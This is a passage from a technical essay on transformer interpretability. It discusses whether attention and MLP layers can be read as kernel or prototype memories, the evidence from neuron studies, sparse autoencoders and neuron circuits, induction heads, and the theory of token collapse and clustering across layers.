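Lu and Yang tested whether the softmax is necessary by replacing it with the ReLU after a normalisation similar to TokenFormer's. In a small GPT-2-style model with rotary embeddings and a short convolution over neighbouring tokens, the ReLU version reached a loss of 3.048 and the softmax version 3.047. On a set of synthetic memory and copying tasks, the ReLU version averaged 80.5% and the softmax version 80.2%. Without the rotary embeddings and the convolution, the ReLU version had a lower loss than the softmax version (3.26 against 3.95) but a lower score on the synthetic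 tasks (44.3% against 50.7%).

The paper's own architecture, HyperMLP, goes beyond this translation. In ordinary attention each hidden unit belongs to one token, but HyperMLP adds learned matrices that combine units from different positions. A gated version, HyperGLU, uses one set of scores to select units and another to set their strength. With 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, HyperGLU had an average rank of 1.9 among eight architectures on 16 benchmark scores, compared with 4.2 for softmax attention. Most of the improvement seems to come from combining positions, since adding this step to a ReLU model raised the average on the synthetic tasks from 66.8% to 81.0%. HyperGLU's success is therefore weak evidence that attention is best understood as an MLP, though that idea clearly helped in designing the architecture.

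### What does a two-way rewriting establish?

Both translations show only that one kind of layer can carry out the other's computation, with some overhead. Neither is evidence of what layers learn in training.

The translations also do not undo each other. If we convert a neuron into a head by Huben and Morris's method and then read that head as an MLP in Lu and Yang's way, we get two hidden units, one for the current token and one for the extra token. The value of the current token's unit is $(w_j \cdot n)\, o_j$, which changes with the input, whereas the original neuron has the fixed value $o_j$. The description we choose therefore determines which vectors count as the stored keys and values.

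However an MLP layer is described, it responds to deletions differently from a softmax head, which matters for experiments on a model. Deleting a neuron from an MLP layer, gated or ungated, removes that neuron's term and leaves the others unchanged, whereas deleting a token from a softmax head increases the weights of all the remaining tokens. In the example with values of 10, 20 and 30, deleting the first neuron lowers the MLP's output from 31.6 to 12.1, while deleting the same item from the softmax average raises the result from 13.3 to 21.2.

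## Are MLP neurons prototypes?

MLP neurons have the form of prototype units once normalisation fixes the length of their inputs, but the form alone reveals little about what they store. In trained language models, researchers can name a pattern for many neurons by looking at the inputs that activate them most. But these neurons also respond to many other inputs, and a layer's output usually combines contributions from hundreds of neurons.

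### Half-spaces and stored points

A typical prototype unit is radial, meaning its response depends only on the distance between the input $x$ and a stored point $p$. A Gaussian kernel centred on $p$ is one example.

An MLP neuron instead computes a dot product. With the ReLU, its response is $\text{ReLU}(w \cdot x + b)$, which depends only on how far the input extends in the direction of the key $w$. The neuron responds to every input in a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary, and its response grows without limit as the input moves further from that boundary into the half-space. In the table, the Gaussian's stored point and the neuron's key are both $(1, 0)$, with $\sigma = 1$ and $b = 0$.

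| Input | Distance from (1, 0) | Gaussian unit | ReLU neuron |
|--|--|--|--|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| (−1, 0) | 2 | 0.14 | 0 |
| (1, 5) | 5 | 0.00 | 1 |
| (10, 0) | 9 | 0.00 | 10 |

The neuron responds most to the input farthest from its key and does not respond to a much closer one. No input is its best match, because a longer input in the same direction always produces a larger response. If inputs could have any length, an MLP neuron would not be a prototype unit.

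### Normalisation puts the inputs on a sphere

Inputs to a transformer's MLP layer cannot be of any length. Leaving its learned scale aside for the moment, RMSNorm gives every vector the same length, $R = \sqrt d$, so all the inputs lie on a sphere. Let $p = Rw/\|w\|$ be the point on that sphere in the direction of the key, and let $D$ be the distance from an input $n$ to $p$. Since both vectors have length $R$,

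$$D^2 = 2R^2 - \frac{2R}{\|w\|}\, w \cdot n$$

As with normalised queries and keys, a larger dot product now means a smaller distance. Solving for $w \cdot n$ and substituting it into the neuron's formula gives

$$\text{ReLU}(w \cdot n + b) = A \max\!\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{D^2}{h^2}\right), \qquad A = \|w\|R + b, \qquad h^2 = 2R^2 + \frac{2Rb}{\|w\|}$$

provided $A$ is positive. (If it isn't, the neuron never fires.) This is $A$ times the Epanechnikov kernel, the same compact kernel that appears in sparse attention. The neuron responds most at $p$, less as the distance grows, and not at all beyond $h$. It fires on a cap of the sphere centred on $p$, and a more negative bias makes the cap smaller. A GELU neuron behaves in nearly the same way, except that its response dips slightly below zero just outside the cap.

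The claim of form is therefore correct for a ReLU neuron, but it doesn't tell us how close an input must be.

In high dimensions, a neuron can activate on inputs that are not at all close to its key. The residual stream of Llama 3 8B has 4,096 dimensions. The cosine between a key and a random vector in that space has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016, so even a cosine of 0.05 is unusual.

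| Cosine at which the neuron starts to fire | Angle from the key | Random inputs that activate it |
|--|--|--|
| 0 | 90° | 50% |
| 0.02 | 88.9° | 10% |
| 0.05 | 87.1° | 0.07% |
| 0.1 | 84.3° | fewer than one in ten billion |

A threshold at a cosine of 0.05 excludes 99.93% of random inputs, but it still admits inputs 87 degrees from the neuron's key, which are almost perpendicular to it. An input at the edge of the cap is 97% as far from $p$ as a perpendicular one would be. The random inputs that pass have an average cosine of 0.054, so most are near the edge. Two of them can be almost perpendicular to each other, sharing only a small component along the key.

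Real inputs, unlike random ones, tend to share large components and occupy a small part of the sphere, so these percentages don't predict how often a trained neuron fires. But the calculation shows that rare firing is weak evidence of closeness. A neuron that fires on one token in a thousand could be responding to inputs that barely resemble its key. A researcher would have to measure the angles between those inputs and the key to find out.

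### Learned scales and gates

Real normalisation layers then apply their learned scales and shifts, which move the input off the sphere. If $u$ is the vector on the sphere, $\gamma$ the scales and $\beta$ the shifts (zero in RMSNorm), then the neuron's input is $n = \gamma \odot u + \beta$ and its score is

$$w \cdot n + b = (\gamma \odot w) \cdot u + (w \cdot \beta + b)$$

The spherical argument still works if we move the scales into the key and the shifts into the bias. The centre of the cap is then in the direction of $\gamma \odot w$. (With layer normalisation, we must also subtract the mean of that vector's entries, since the inputs have a mean of zero.)

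The raw key points in a different direction from the prototype. For example, if the key is $(1, 1)$ and the scales are 3 and 1, the score is $3u_1 + u_2$, which is largest when $u$ points along $(3, 1)$. After scaling, that input points along $(9, 1)$, which is 39 degrees from the key. An input that points along the key after scaling gets 60% of the maximum score.

The argument applies less well to gated neurons. A SwiGLU neuron's response depends on two directions, $g$ and $w$. If the gate's score is large enough for the SiLU to act like a ReLU, the neuron adds the largest multiple of its output vector when the input lies halfway between $g$ and $w$, and subtracts the largest multiple when the input lies halfway between $g$ and $-w$. Such a neuron therefore has two prototypes with opposite effects. Gated layers also usually have no biases, so unless the normalisation adds a shift, every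 gate opens over exactly half the sphere. However, a component that all real inputs share can act like a bias.

### From features to prototypes

A small change to the activation function can push neurons towards storing whole prototypes. Krotov and Hopfield (2016), in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, showed this with a generalisation of the Hopfield network. Their memory holds patterns $\xi^1, \ldots, \xi^K$ and gives each possible state $\sigma$ an energy:

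$$E(\sigma) = -\sum_\mu F(\xi^\mu \cdot \sigma), \qquad F(x) = \max(0, x)^n$$

With $n = 2$ and no cut-off at zero, this is the original network. It fails when it holds too many patterns, because several of them contribute similar amounts to the energy. Dehghani's example is a blend of three stored patterns, which can be a stable state even though nobody stored it. A higher power favours the best match more strongly. Krotov and Hopfield calculate that a network of 100 units can store about 11 random patterns without errors at $n = 2$, 360 at $n = 3$ and 7,240 at $n = 4$.

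To classify images, they made each stored pattern out of two parts, the pixels of an image and one entry for each possible label. The network holds the pixels $v$ fixed and compares the energy with a label switched on and off. If the label entries start close to zero, the difference in energy is approximately proportional to the derivative of $F$, and the output for label $\alpha$ becomes

$$c_\alpha = g\!\left(\sum_\mu \xi^\mu_\alpha\, f(\xi^\mu \cdot v)\right), \qquad f = F'$$

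Apart from the final function $g$, this is an MLP layer without biases. The pixel part of each pattern is a neuron's key, the label part is its value, and the activation function is the derivative of the energy function. At $n = 2$ the derivative is $2\max(0, x)$, which is twice the ReLU.

Suppose one pattern's dot product with the input is 10 and another's is 8. The better match gets 1.25 times the weight of the other at $n = 2$, and $1.25^{29}$, or about 650, times the weight at $n = 30$. A network with a high power can therefore rely on one stored pattern per image, while one with a low power has to combine several.

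Krotov and Hopfield tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 2,000 neurons per network. At $n = 2$ and $n = 3$, the learned keys did not look like digits, and most neurons supported three to five labels. At $n = 20$, many keys looked like digits, and at $n = 30$ most looked like whole digits or large parts of them. More than 40% of the neurons at $n = 30$ supported only one label. For over 8,000 of the 10,000 test images, every other neuron contributed less than 90% as much as the strongest one.

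Prototypes did not clearly improve accuracy. The ReLU networks at $n = 2$ had error rates of around 1.6%, the networks at $n = 3$ did slightly better, and those near $n = 20$ remained competitive. Krotov and Hopfield changed the training loss along with $n$. They raised each output's error to a power between 4 and 8 for small $n$, and to about 60 for $n = 20$ and 30. Some of the shift towards prototypes may therefore come from the loss.

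Krotov and Hopfield group activation functions by how fast they grow for large inputs. The GELU and the SiLU grow linearly, like the ReLU at $n = 2$, while a SwiGLU neuron's response grows with the square of its input, like the activation at $n = 3$. Neurons in their networks learned features at both values of $n$. This comparison is only suggestive, because their networks had no biases. With a bias of −7.5, a ReLU neuron turns scores of 10 and 8 into 2.5 and 0.5, so the better match gets five times the weight. Training could make an ordinary neuron more like a prototype by giving it such a bias.

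### Could a low activation mean a match?

Everything so far assumes that a strong response means a good match. Oursland (2024), in *Neural Networks Use Distance Metrics*, proposes the reverse: a neuron measures how far an input is from a prototype, so a response of zero is a perfect match. The mathematical basis is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how many standard deviations a point is from the mean of some data. Along one principal direction $v$ with variance $\lambda$, the distance from the mean $\mu$ is

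$$\left|\lambda^{-1/2}\, v \cdot (x - \mu)\right|$$

This has the form $|w \cdot x + b|$, a neuron with an absolute-value activation. Two ReLU neurons can compute it, because $|z| = \text{ReLU}(z) + \text{ReLU}(-z)$.

Oursland trained MNIST networks with one hidden layer and then altered each neuron's score just before the activation function. The table gives average accuracy on the training images over 20 runs.

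| Change to each score | ReLU | Absolute value |
|--|--|--|
| None | 98.3% | 99.99% |
| Multiply by 10 | 98.3% | 99.99% |
| Multiply by 0.1 | 98.1% | 99.98% |
| Cap at 50% of the maximum | 98.1% | 99.6% |
| Cap at 10% of the maximum | 87.6% | 71.1% |
| Shift down by 25% of the neuron's range | 90.2% | 49.0% |
| Shift up by 25% of the neuron's range | 81.6% | 23.4% |

Shifting the scores did much more damage than rescaling them, and Oursland takes this as evidence that the networks use distances from the boundary rather than the strength of large activations. But the rescaling test cannot distinguish the two interpretations. Multiplying every hidden activation by ten multiplies every output score by ten, apart from the output biases, so the same digit usually still has the highest score. The shifts also activate neurons that should be inactive, or the reverse, which would harm a network under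 either interpretation. The capping test is more informative because it suggests that differences among the strongest activations matter little for this task, although it doesn't show that zero means a match. Oursland acknowledges that the experiments cannot rule out the usual interpretation.

In a follow-up, *Neural Networks Learn Distance Metrics*, Oursland (2025) built MNIST networks whose output layer had to give the correct digit either the largest activation or the smallest. With the ReLU, the "smallest" version reached about 95% to 96% accuracy, while the "largest" version reached only 40% to 56% across the paper's results. This fits the distance reading, but many output neurons in the failed networks had stopped responding to any input, a well-known problem with the ReLU. With the absolute value, the "largest" version did better, reaching about 95% to 96%, compared with 90% to 92%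 for the "smallest" version. A layer that explicitly computes the distance to a learned point did better than all of these, at up to 97.6%, so prototypes are clearly a workable design for classifying digits.

In the latest version of the theory, set out in *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (Oursland, 2026), a ReLU neuron's prototype is the whole half-space where the neuron outputs zero. A network of 64 such units learned weights that look like handwritten digits. However, its training loss was lowest when at least one unit had a low output, so low outputs meant a match by design. Ordinary language models have no such loss in their MLP layers.

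This reading seems implausible for a language model. For the neuron with a threshold at a cosine of 0.05, the "prototype" would contain 99.93% of random inputs, all of them perfect matches. A silent ReLU neuron also adds nothing to the residual stream, so a match could affect later layers only through the absence of the neuron's usual output.

### The texts that activate a neuron

The best-known evidence about real language models comes from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, which studied a model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 16 layers of 4,096 ReLU neurons each. For 10 random neurons in every layer, the researchers found the 25 sentence beginnings in the training data that activated each neuron most strongly. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25.

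They found at least one pattern for each of the 160 neurons, and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the sentence beginnings fitted some pattern. In layers 1 to 9, the patterns were mostly shallow, such as texts that end in the word "substitutes". In layers 10 to 16, more of them concerned meaning, such as texts about television programmes. A second test on 1,600 neurons supported this difference. Deleting the last word changed the neurons' responses more than deleting the first, but deleting the last word had less effect in the upper layers.

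A stored memory should also have a useful value. To check this, the researchers multiplied each neuron's output vector by the matrix that converts the model's final vectors into word scores. They then compared the highest-scoring word with the word that followed the text that had activated the neuron most. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. In the upper layers they matched for up to 3.5% of neurons, compared with 0.0004% for random guesses. Some upper-layer neurons evidently link a pattern to a likely next word, but this simple test detects only a small minority of them.

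The patterns are evidence about what neurons respond to, but they do not show that each neuron stores one prototype. Neurons averaged 3.6 patterns each, and the patterns came from only the 25 strongest examples per neuron in a collection of about 100 million words. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons, so an average neuron must have fired on millions of inputs that nobody looked at. If inputs were spread evenly over a sphere, a neuron in this 1,024-dimensional model that fired on 10% of them would have a cap reaching 88 degrees from its centre.

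### Neurons with several unrelated triggers

The patterns a neuron responds to need not be related. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small one-layer model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, and calls such neurons polysemantic.

In a high-dimensional space, one neuron can easily respond to several unrelated patterns. Suppose four patterns correspond to perpendicular directions in the input, and a neuron's key is their sum. The key then has a cosine of 0.5 with each pattern, so each can activate the neuron strongly. With 400 perpendicular patterns, the cosine is 0.05, the threshold in the earlier example. The four-pattern neuron's most activating input is an equal mixture of all four, something like a Korean citation inside a web request inside a conversation. By the spherical argument, that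 mixture is the neuron's prototype, but it doesn't correspond to any text the model is likely to process.

One possible cause is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. For example, a layer with 100 neurons could represent 4,950 features by assigning each one a different pair of neurons. Each neuron would then belong to many pairs, so identifying a feature would require both of its neurons. This works only if few features are active at once, because otherwise their pairs would overlap.

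Bricken and colleagues originally hoped to avoid polysemantic neurons by training models in which very few neurons are active at once. Even when they allowed only one active neuron, which makes superposition impossible, the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with a toy model that has one neuron, either on or off, and four equally common features, each followed by a different word. If the neuron responds only to the first feature, the model predicts that feature's word perfectly but has to guess among three words the rest of the time, so its average loss is $\frac34 \ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron responds to two of the features, the model always has to guess between two words, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training to predict the next word therefore favours the neuron that responds to two unrelated features. This is a serious problem for the prototype reading because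 it suggests that neurons would remain polysemantic even if a model had enough of them to represent every feature separately.

### Neurons and sparse autoencoder features

If features are combinations of neurons, a sparse autoencoder might recover them. This small network learns to rebuild each of a layer's activation vectors as a sum of a few feature directions from a large dictionary. Many interpretability researchers adopted these features in place of neurons. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this switch improved interpretability.

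In one of their tests, a language model reads text that activates a neuron or feature, writes a short description of what activates it, and uses the description to predict activations on new text. The table gives the score for these predictions, where 1 is perfect, and the share of the variation in the MLP layer's output that each method accounts for. Both models' results come from a middle layer.

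| What the test describes | Gemma 2 2B: score | Gemma 2 2B: output explained | Llama 3.1 8B: score | Llama 3.1 8B: output explained |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.78 | 70% | 0.82 | 59% |
| All neurons | 0.71 | 100% | 0.75 | 100% |
| Only the ten strongest neurons at each token | 0.77 | 16% | 0.81 | 24% |
| Neurons with random weights | 0.68 | 100% | 0.66 | 100% |

Neurons scored close to the autoencoder features, but also fairly close to untrained neurons. In Gemma 2 2B, training raised the neurons' score by only 0.03. Texts that activate a random direction can also resemble one another, so a pattern among the strongest examples isn't enough to show that training produced it. This problem also applies to the earlier study, which didn't compare its neurons with random ones.

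One of the researchers also rated 50 neurons and 50 autoencoder features from Gemma 2 2B without knowing which were which. The researcher saw no clear pattern for 36 of the neurons and 35 of the features, so the two were about equally hard to interpret. The annotators in the earlier study may have succeeded with every neuron because they only had to find a pattern shared by three texts out of 25, while this rating looked for a clear pattern in ten texts, which is a stricter standard.

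A transcoder, a sparse network that imitates the whole MLP layer, did better, with 23 of its 50 features uninterpretable. However, more of its features concerned only surface patterns such as single words. Ye and colleagues also compared the output vectors of the transcoder's features with those of the original neurons. For 66% of the features, even the most similar neuron had a cosine similarity below 0.3. This comparison does not show whether the transcoder separated patterns that the neurons mix together or found patterns that the layer does not use.

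### Many weak responses

Measurements suggest that no single neuron or small group of neurons dominates an MLP layer's output. The layer would need such dominance to work as the prototype interpretation suggests, by finding the stored pattern nearest to its input and returning the value that goes with it.

In the Wikipedia model, about 400 to 2,000 of a layer's 4,096 neurons (10% to 50%) are active at once. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* compared the top-scoring word from each layer's whole output with the top-scoring word from each of its neurons. In every layer, for at least about 68% of inputs, the layer's top word came from adding the neurons' outputs together and was not the top word of any single neuron.

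Descriptions fit the ten strongest neurons in the table above almost as well as they fit autoencoder features, but together those neurons explain only 16% to 24% of the variation in the layer's output. The rest comes from thousands of weaker responses, which are harder to describe. Many weak responses can add up to as much as a strong one. Suppose one neuron has a weight of 3 and another 1,000 each have a weight of 0.1, and all their output vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. The strong neuron contributes a vector of length 3, and the weak ones together contribute a vector of length 3.2.

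Some neurons fire on most tokens, which makes them easier to understand as half-spaces than as prototypes. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (Balogh, 2026) found seven neurons in the last layer of the smallest GPT-2 model that usually fire together on ordinary text, one of them on 78% of all tokens. An eighth, neuron 2123, fires on 11% of tokens, mostly when the seven are inactive. Removing the layer's output raised perplexity by 43% at tokens where none of the seven fired, and by 10% where all of them did. The seven neurons therefore indicate how much the layer matters at a given token, rather than matching a stored pattern.

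Balogh argues that such neurons act as switches, with their on-or-off state deciding which tokens get substantial processing. The evidence for this is mixed. The on-or-off states of eight neurons predicted with 79.2% accuracy whether a token was in the quarter with the most nonlinear processing. Their exact activations did no better, but always answering "no" would be right 75% of the time. The exact activations were also better than the on-or-off states at predicting the size of the layer's output. Neuron 2123 and the most active of the seven are 96% mutually exclusive by Balogh's measure, but two independent neurons with the same firing rates would score 89%. Switching off neuron 2123 changed perplexity by less than 0.1%, and the arrangement did not reappear in the two larger GPT-2 models Balogh examined.

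### Small circuits of neurons

Although a layer's full output depends on many neurons, a small number can control one specific behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the neurons that make Llama 3.1 8B choose "are" after "The parents" and "is" after "The parent". They estimated each neuron's influence on the choice, kept the most influential ones, and fixed all the others at their average activations. About 200 of the model's almost 460,000 neurons were enough to reproduce nearly all of its preference for the correct verb. Fixing only those 200 removed nearly all of the preference.

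Circuits built from MLP neurons were as sparse as those researchers had built from autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons had favoured autoencoders partly because they used the entries of the MLP layer's output vector, where all the neurons' contributions are mixed together. Circuits built from the neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from those entries, and a better method for estimating each neuron's influence closed the remaining gap with autoencoders.

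The result is compatible with the evidence about weak responses. Fixing a neuron at its average preserves its usual contribution and removes only the part that varies from sentence to sentence. The test measures a difference between two verb forms, and most weakly active neurons probably contribute about equally to both. Two hundred neurons can therefore carry the information about singular and plural while thousands of others supply the rest of the output.

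Arora and colleagues also traced how the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 influential neurons for this question and sorted 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 similar questions, changing the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital. These experiments are better evidence than lists of activating texts, because they show that the neurons affect the answer as expected from their descriptions.

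These results support the claim that some neurons store content, but the stored patterns don't always match the concepts the researchers have in mind. For example, one of the two neurons in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one of the neurons that help the model say "Austin" responds to words ending in "un". The 23 neurons make up 9% of the circuit, and the researchers chose them because their descriptions made sense. Changing the group labelled "state" did not alter the model's top answer.

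## What happens to the description when layers are stacked?

Describing each layer correctly is not enough to describe the whole model, because each layer's kernel compares vectors that earlier layers have changed. In the first layer, those vectors represent only a token and perhaps its position. In the twentieth, they also include the outputs of nineteen attention layers and nineteen MLP layers, so two vectors can be close for reasons that have little to do with the tokens at their positions.

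Two attention layers are enough to show this. Let $e_s$ be the vector at position $s$ before the first layer, and suppose this layer has a single head with weights $\alpha_{su}$ and a combined matrix $C = W_O W_V$. Leaving out normalisation and MLP layers, the vector after the first layer is $x_s = e_s + \sum_u \alpha_{su}\, C e_u$. A second-layer head with score matrix $W$ then computes

$$x_t^\top W x_s = e_t^\top W e_s + \sum_u \alpha_{su}\, e_t^\top W C e_u + \sum_u \alpha_{tu}\,(C e_u)^\top W e_s + \sum_{u,v} \alpha_{tu}\alpha_{sv}\,(C e_u)^\top W C e_v$$

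The first term compares the two original vectors, and the second compares the original vector at $t$ with what the first head copied to $s$. Elhage and colleagues call this second case K-composition, because the first head's output enters through the key. With 12 heads in the first layer, the score would have 13² = 169 such terms. MLP layers make the problem harder because their nonlinearity rules out this kind of expansion.

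### Induction heads

An induction head uses the second term to continue a repeated sequence. When the current token has occurred before, the head attends to the token that followed it last time and raises that token's probability. This mechanism requires two heads in different layers.

As an example, we use the text A B C A, preceded by a special start token. In the first layer, a previous-token head copies each token's identity to the next position. In the second layer, the induction head computes its query from the current token, its keys from the copied tokens and its values from the tokens' own identities. If a match between query and key scores 6 and a mismatch scores 0, the induction head computes the following for the final A.

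| Token (value) | Copied from the previous position (key) | Score for the query A | Weight |
|--|--|--|--|
| start | start | 0 | 0.0025 |
| A | start | 0 | 0.0025 |
| B | A | 6 | 0.990 |
| C | B | 0 | 0.0025 |
| A | C | 0 | 0.0025 |

The head returns a vector that is 99% B, so the model predicts B.

The second head is an exact kernel-weighted average, but its kernel depends on more than the two tokens being compared. In this text, the kernel value for the query A and the token B is $e^6$, or about 403. In the text A C B A, the value for the same pair is 1, and C gets 99% of the weight. The kernel measures whether the token before $s$ is the same as the token at $t$, which we can understand only if we know what the first head does. If we remove the first head, every score is 0 and every token gets a weight of 0.2. The first head's purpose is just as hard to see in isolation, because copying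 the previous token is useful only if a later layer reads the copy.

Elhage and colleagues found such pairs of heads in small models without MLP layers. They tested the induction heads on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary language statistics are no help, and the heads still attended to the right tokens. However, the two-head account was incomplete. A software error had affected their diagram of which heads read from which, and the corrected version showed that two of the induction heads also read from a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens.

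### Averages of averages

An induction head needs the first layer to keep different tokens distinct, but repeated averaging alone would make them more alike. Suppose three tokens are points on a line at 0, 1 and 3. In each round, every point moves to the Gaussian-weighted average of all three, with bandwidth 1 and weights recalculated from the current positions.

| Round | First point | Second point | Third point | Distance from first to third |
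|--|--|--|--|--|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 2.73 | 2.34 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 2.36 | 1.70 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1.81 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 1.13 | 1.13 | 1.29 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.18 | 0.0009 |

The collapse speeds up as the points approach one another, because nearby points give almost equal weight to every point and so get almost equal averages. In each of the last two rounds, the new distance is about a fifth of the cube of the previous distance. A sixth round would reduce the distance to about two ten-billionths.

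Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, proved that pure attention collapses in the same way. Let $\delta_0$ measure how far the token vectors are from all being equal, and let $\delta_L$ be the same measure after $L$ layers of $H$ heads each. If $\beta$ bounds the size of the weight matrices, then

$$\delta_L \le \left(\frac{4\beta H}{\sqrt d}\right)^{(3^L-1)/2} \delta_0^{\,3^L}$$

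The exponent $3^L$ means every layer roughly cubes the remaining differences. Researchers call this convergence rank collapse, because a matrix whose rows are all the same has rank one. Over-smoothing is a broader term for tokens becoming too similar. The bound guarantees collapse only if the weights and the initial differences are small enough, but Dong and colleagues also observed it well outside that range.

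### Why transformers do not collapse this way

The theorem assumes that each layer replaces its input. A real transformer adds the layer's output to its input, which is called a residual or skip connection. If each point in the example moves only halfway to the average, which imitates a skip connection, the distance after five rounds is still 1.20. The distance still shrinks toward zero, but when the points are close it only halves in each round.

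Dong and colleagues explain the effect by expanding the network into paths. At every layer, a path either goes through one head or skips the layer. The path that skips every layer delivers the original tokens unchanged, so collapse requires the other paths to cancel or outweigh it. Removing the skip connections from three trained language models, BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, made the token vectors collapse rapidly. *Force without transmission* (2026) reports that in networks of 9 to 11 million parameters, weakening the skip connection caused collapse and restoring it brought the rank back, although the prediction loss did not return to that of a healthy network.

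Short paths may also account for most of a model's performance. In small six-layer models trained on three artificial tasks, Dong and colleagues found that paths through a single head reached accuracies above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65, while long paths did little better than guessing. Similarly, Elhage and colleagues found that, with a two-layer model's attention patterns held fixed, removing every term in which a second head moves what a first head had already moved made little difference to the loss. But fixing the patterns preserves the composition through keys that induction heads rely on, so this result is not evidence that induction heads are less important.

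MLP layers can also counteract collapse by enlarging small differences between tokens. The bound accounts for this by multiplying $\beta$ by the largest factor by which an MLP layer can enlarge a difference. The experiment on trained models did not show this benefit, but it wasn't a fair test, because without skip connections the MLP layers received inputs unlike any in their training.

### From one point to several clusters

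With skip connections, a stack of attention layers can move the tokens into more complex arrangements than a single point. *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023) treats the layers as steps in continuous time and the tokens as particles that attract or repel one another. Its model uses the same weights in every layer and has no MLP layers. The paper proves that the rescaled tokens form clusters whose shape depends on the value matrix. If the value matrix is the identity, the tokens approach the corners of a convex polytope, a many-dimensional version of a polygon, from nearly all starting positions. If it has a single largest eigenvalue, which is positive, the tokens approach at most three parallel hyperplanes. The value matrices of trained models are closer to the second case.

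Normalisation changes the outcome again. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (Rigollet, 2025) reviews a model in which tokens stay on a sphere and the value matrix is the identity. This model is exactly a continuous version, with a Gaussian kernel on the sphere, of the three-point procedure, which statisticians call blurring mean-shift. In three or more dimensions, almost every starting arrangement ends in a single cluster. Before that, separate clusters can form and persist for a time that grows exponentially as the kernel narrows, so a model with a fixed number of layers might never reach the single cluster.

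The position of the normalisation step also affects how fast tokens collapse together. When every pair of tokens has the same cosine similarity, the gap between that cosine and 1 shrinks like $e^{-2t}$ with depth $t$ if normalisation follows attention. If normalisation comes before attention, as in GPT-2 and Llama, the gap shrinks like $1/t^2$, which is much slower. Dong and colleagues had concluded that layer normalisation plays no role in rank collapse, which is consistent with Rigollet's result because normalisation here changes the speed of the collapse but does not prevent it.

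With a causal mask, the tokens still merge into a single cluster if the value matrix is the identity, but with some other value matrices they can stay apart. The first token attends only to itself, so if the value matrix has a single largest eigenvalue, that token turns towards the corresponding eigenvector or the opposite direction. Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet conjectured in 2024 that later tokens would nearly always end up in one of those two places if the eigenvalues are distinct and positive. Yi (2026), in *Attention Can Hold Tokens Apart*, disproved this with a two-token example. The value matrix multiplies the first coordinate by 8 and the second by 3, the first token is at $(1, 0)$, and the second is at $(-0.8, 0.6)$. If the second token gives weights of 1/3 to the first token and 2/3 to itself, its average is

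$$\tfrac13(8, 0) + \tfrac23(-6.4, 1.8) = (-1.6, 1.2) = 2\,(-0.8, 0.6)$$

This points in the same direction as the second token, so normalisation returns the token to where it was. The arrangement is stable, and about 38% of 20,000 random starts ended in a similar one. Where tokens settle therefore depends on the queries and keys as well as the value matrix.

### Adding the MLP layer

Most of this theory leaves out MLP layers. Álvarez-López, Geshkovski and Ruiz-Balet (2026), in *Perceptrons and localization of attention's mean-field landscape*, added one to a model with infinitely many tokens on a sphere. When attention makes tokens repel one another, attention alone has a stable state in which they cover the sphere evenly. With an MLP layer, for almost every choice of parameters, the tokens in the resting states are concentrated at separate points. On a circle, and for a narrow enough kernel,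 a stable tight cluster can hold at most about 57% of the tokens, so they don't all collapse into one cluster.

The MLP layer also determines where the clusters form. In ten simulations with attracting tokens and different random starts, the clusters formed in the same places with the MLP layer but in different places without it. This gives the prototype reading some support in the special case where the neurons' keys are perpendicular and each ReLU neuron's output vector equals its key. The energy is then highest when all the tokens lie in the direction of the longest key, which acts as a prototype for all of them. The theory requires every output vector to be parallel to its neuron's key, which training does not enforce.

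All these MLP layers have fixed weights. *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers* (2026) studies a similar model with added noise and trainable MLP layers. Attention first pulls the tokens together, but training can then lead them out of the clustered state. A theory of what attention does to tokens under fixed weights may therefore predict little about a trained model.

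### Do trained models become smoother with depth?

Trained models show some of the predicted smoothing, but much less than pure attention would produce. In *Transformer Meets Twicing*, Abdullaev and Nguyen (2025) found that the average cosine similarity between tokens in DeiT, an image classifier, rose with depth to just under 0.9 in the last layers. Rigollet shows similar growth in ALBERT, but ALBERT, unlike most transformers, uses the same weights in every layer, as the theory assumes. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) describes partial collapse in GPT-2 Medium and vision transformers, where many tokens align but others stay distinct.

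Llama models fit the clustering picture less well. According to *OrthoRank* (2025), tokens in several Llama 2 and Llama 3 models become more similar to the first token, an attention sink, as depth increases. Their similarity to the token at position 50 shows no consistent trend.

A model can also preserve the differences between its tokens when their cosine similarity is high. Suppose every token vector is the sum of a shared vector of length 3 and an individual vector of length 1, all perpendicular to one another. Any two tokens then have a cosine of 0.9, but subtracting the shared vector leaves perpendicular vectors. Dong and colleagues' measure $\delta$ subtracts the shared part, so it is a better test of collapse. Some smoothing may be useful, for instance if it brings together tokens that call for the same prediction. *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations*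 (2026) concludes that collapse is neither always good nor always bad.

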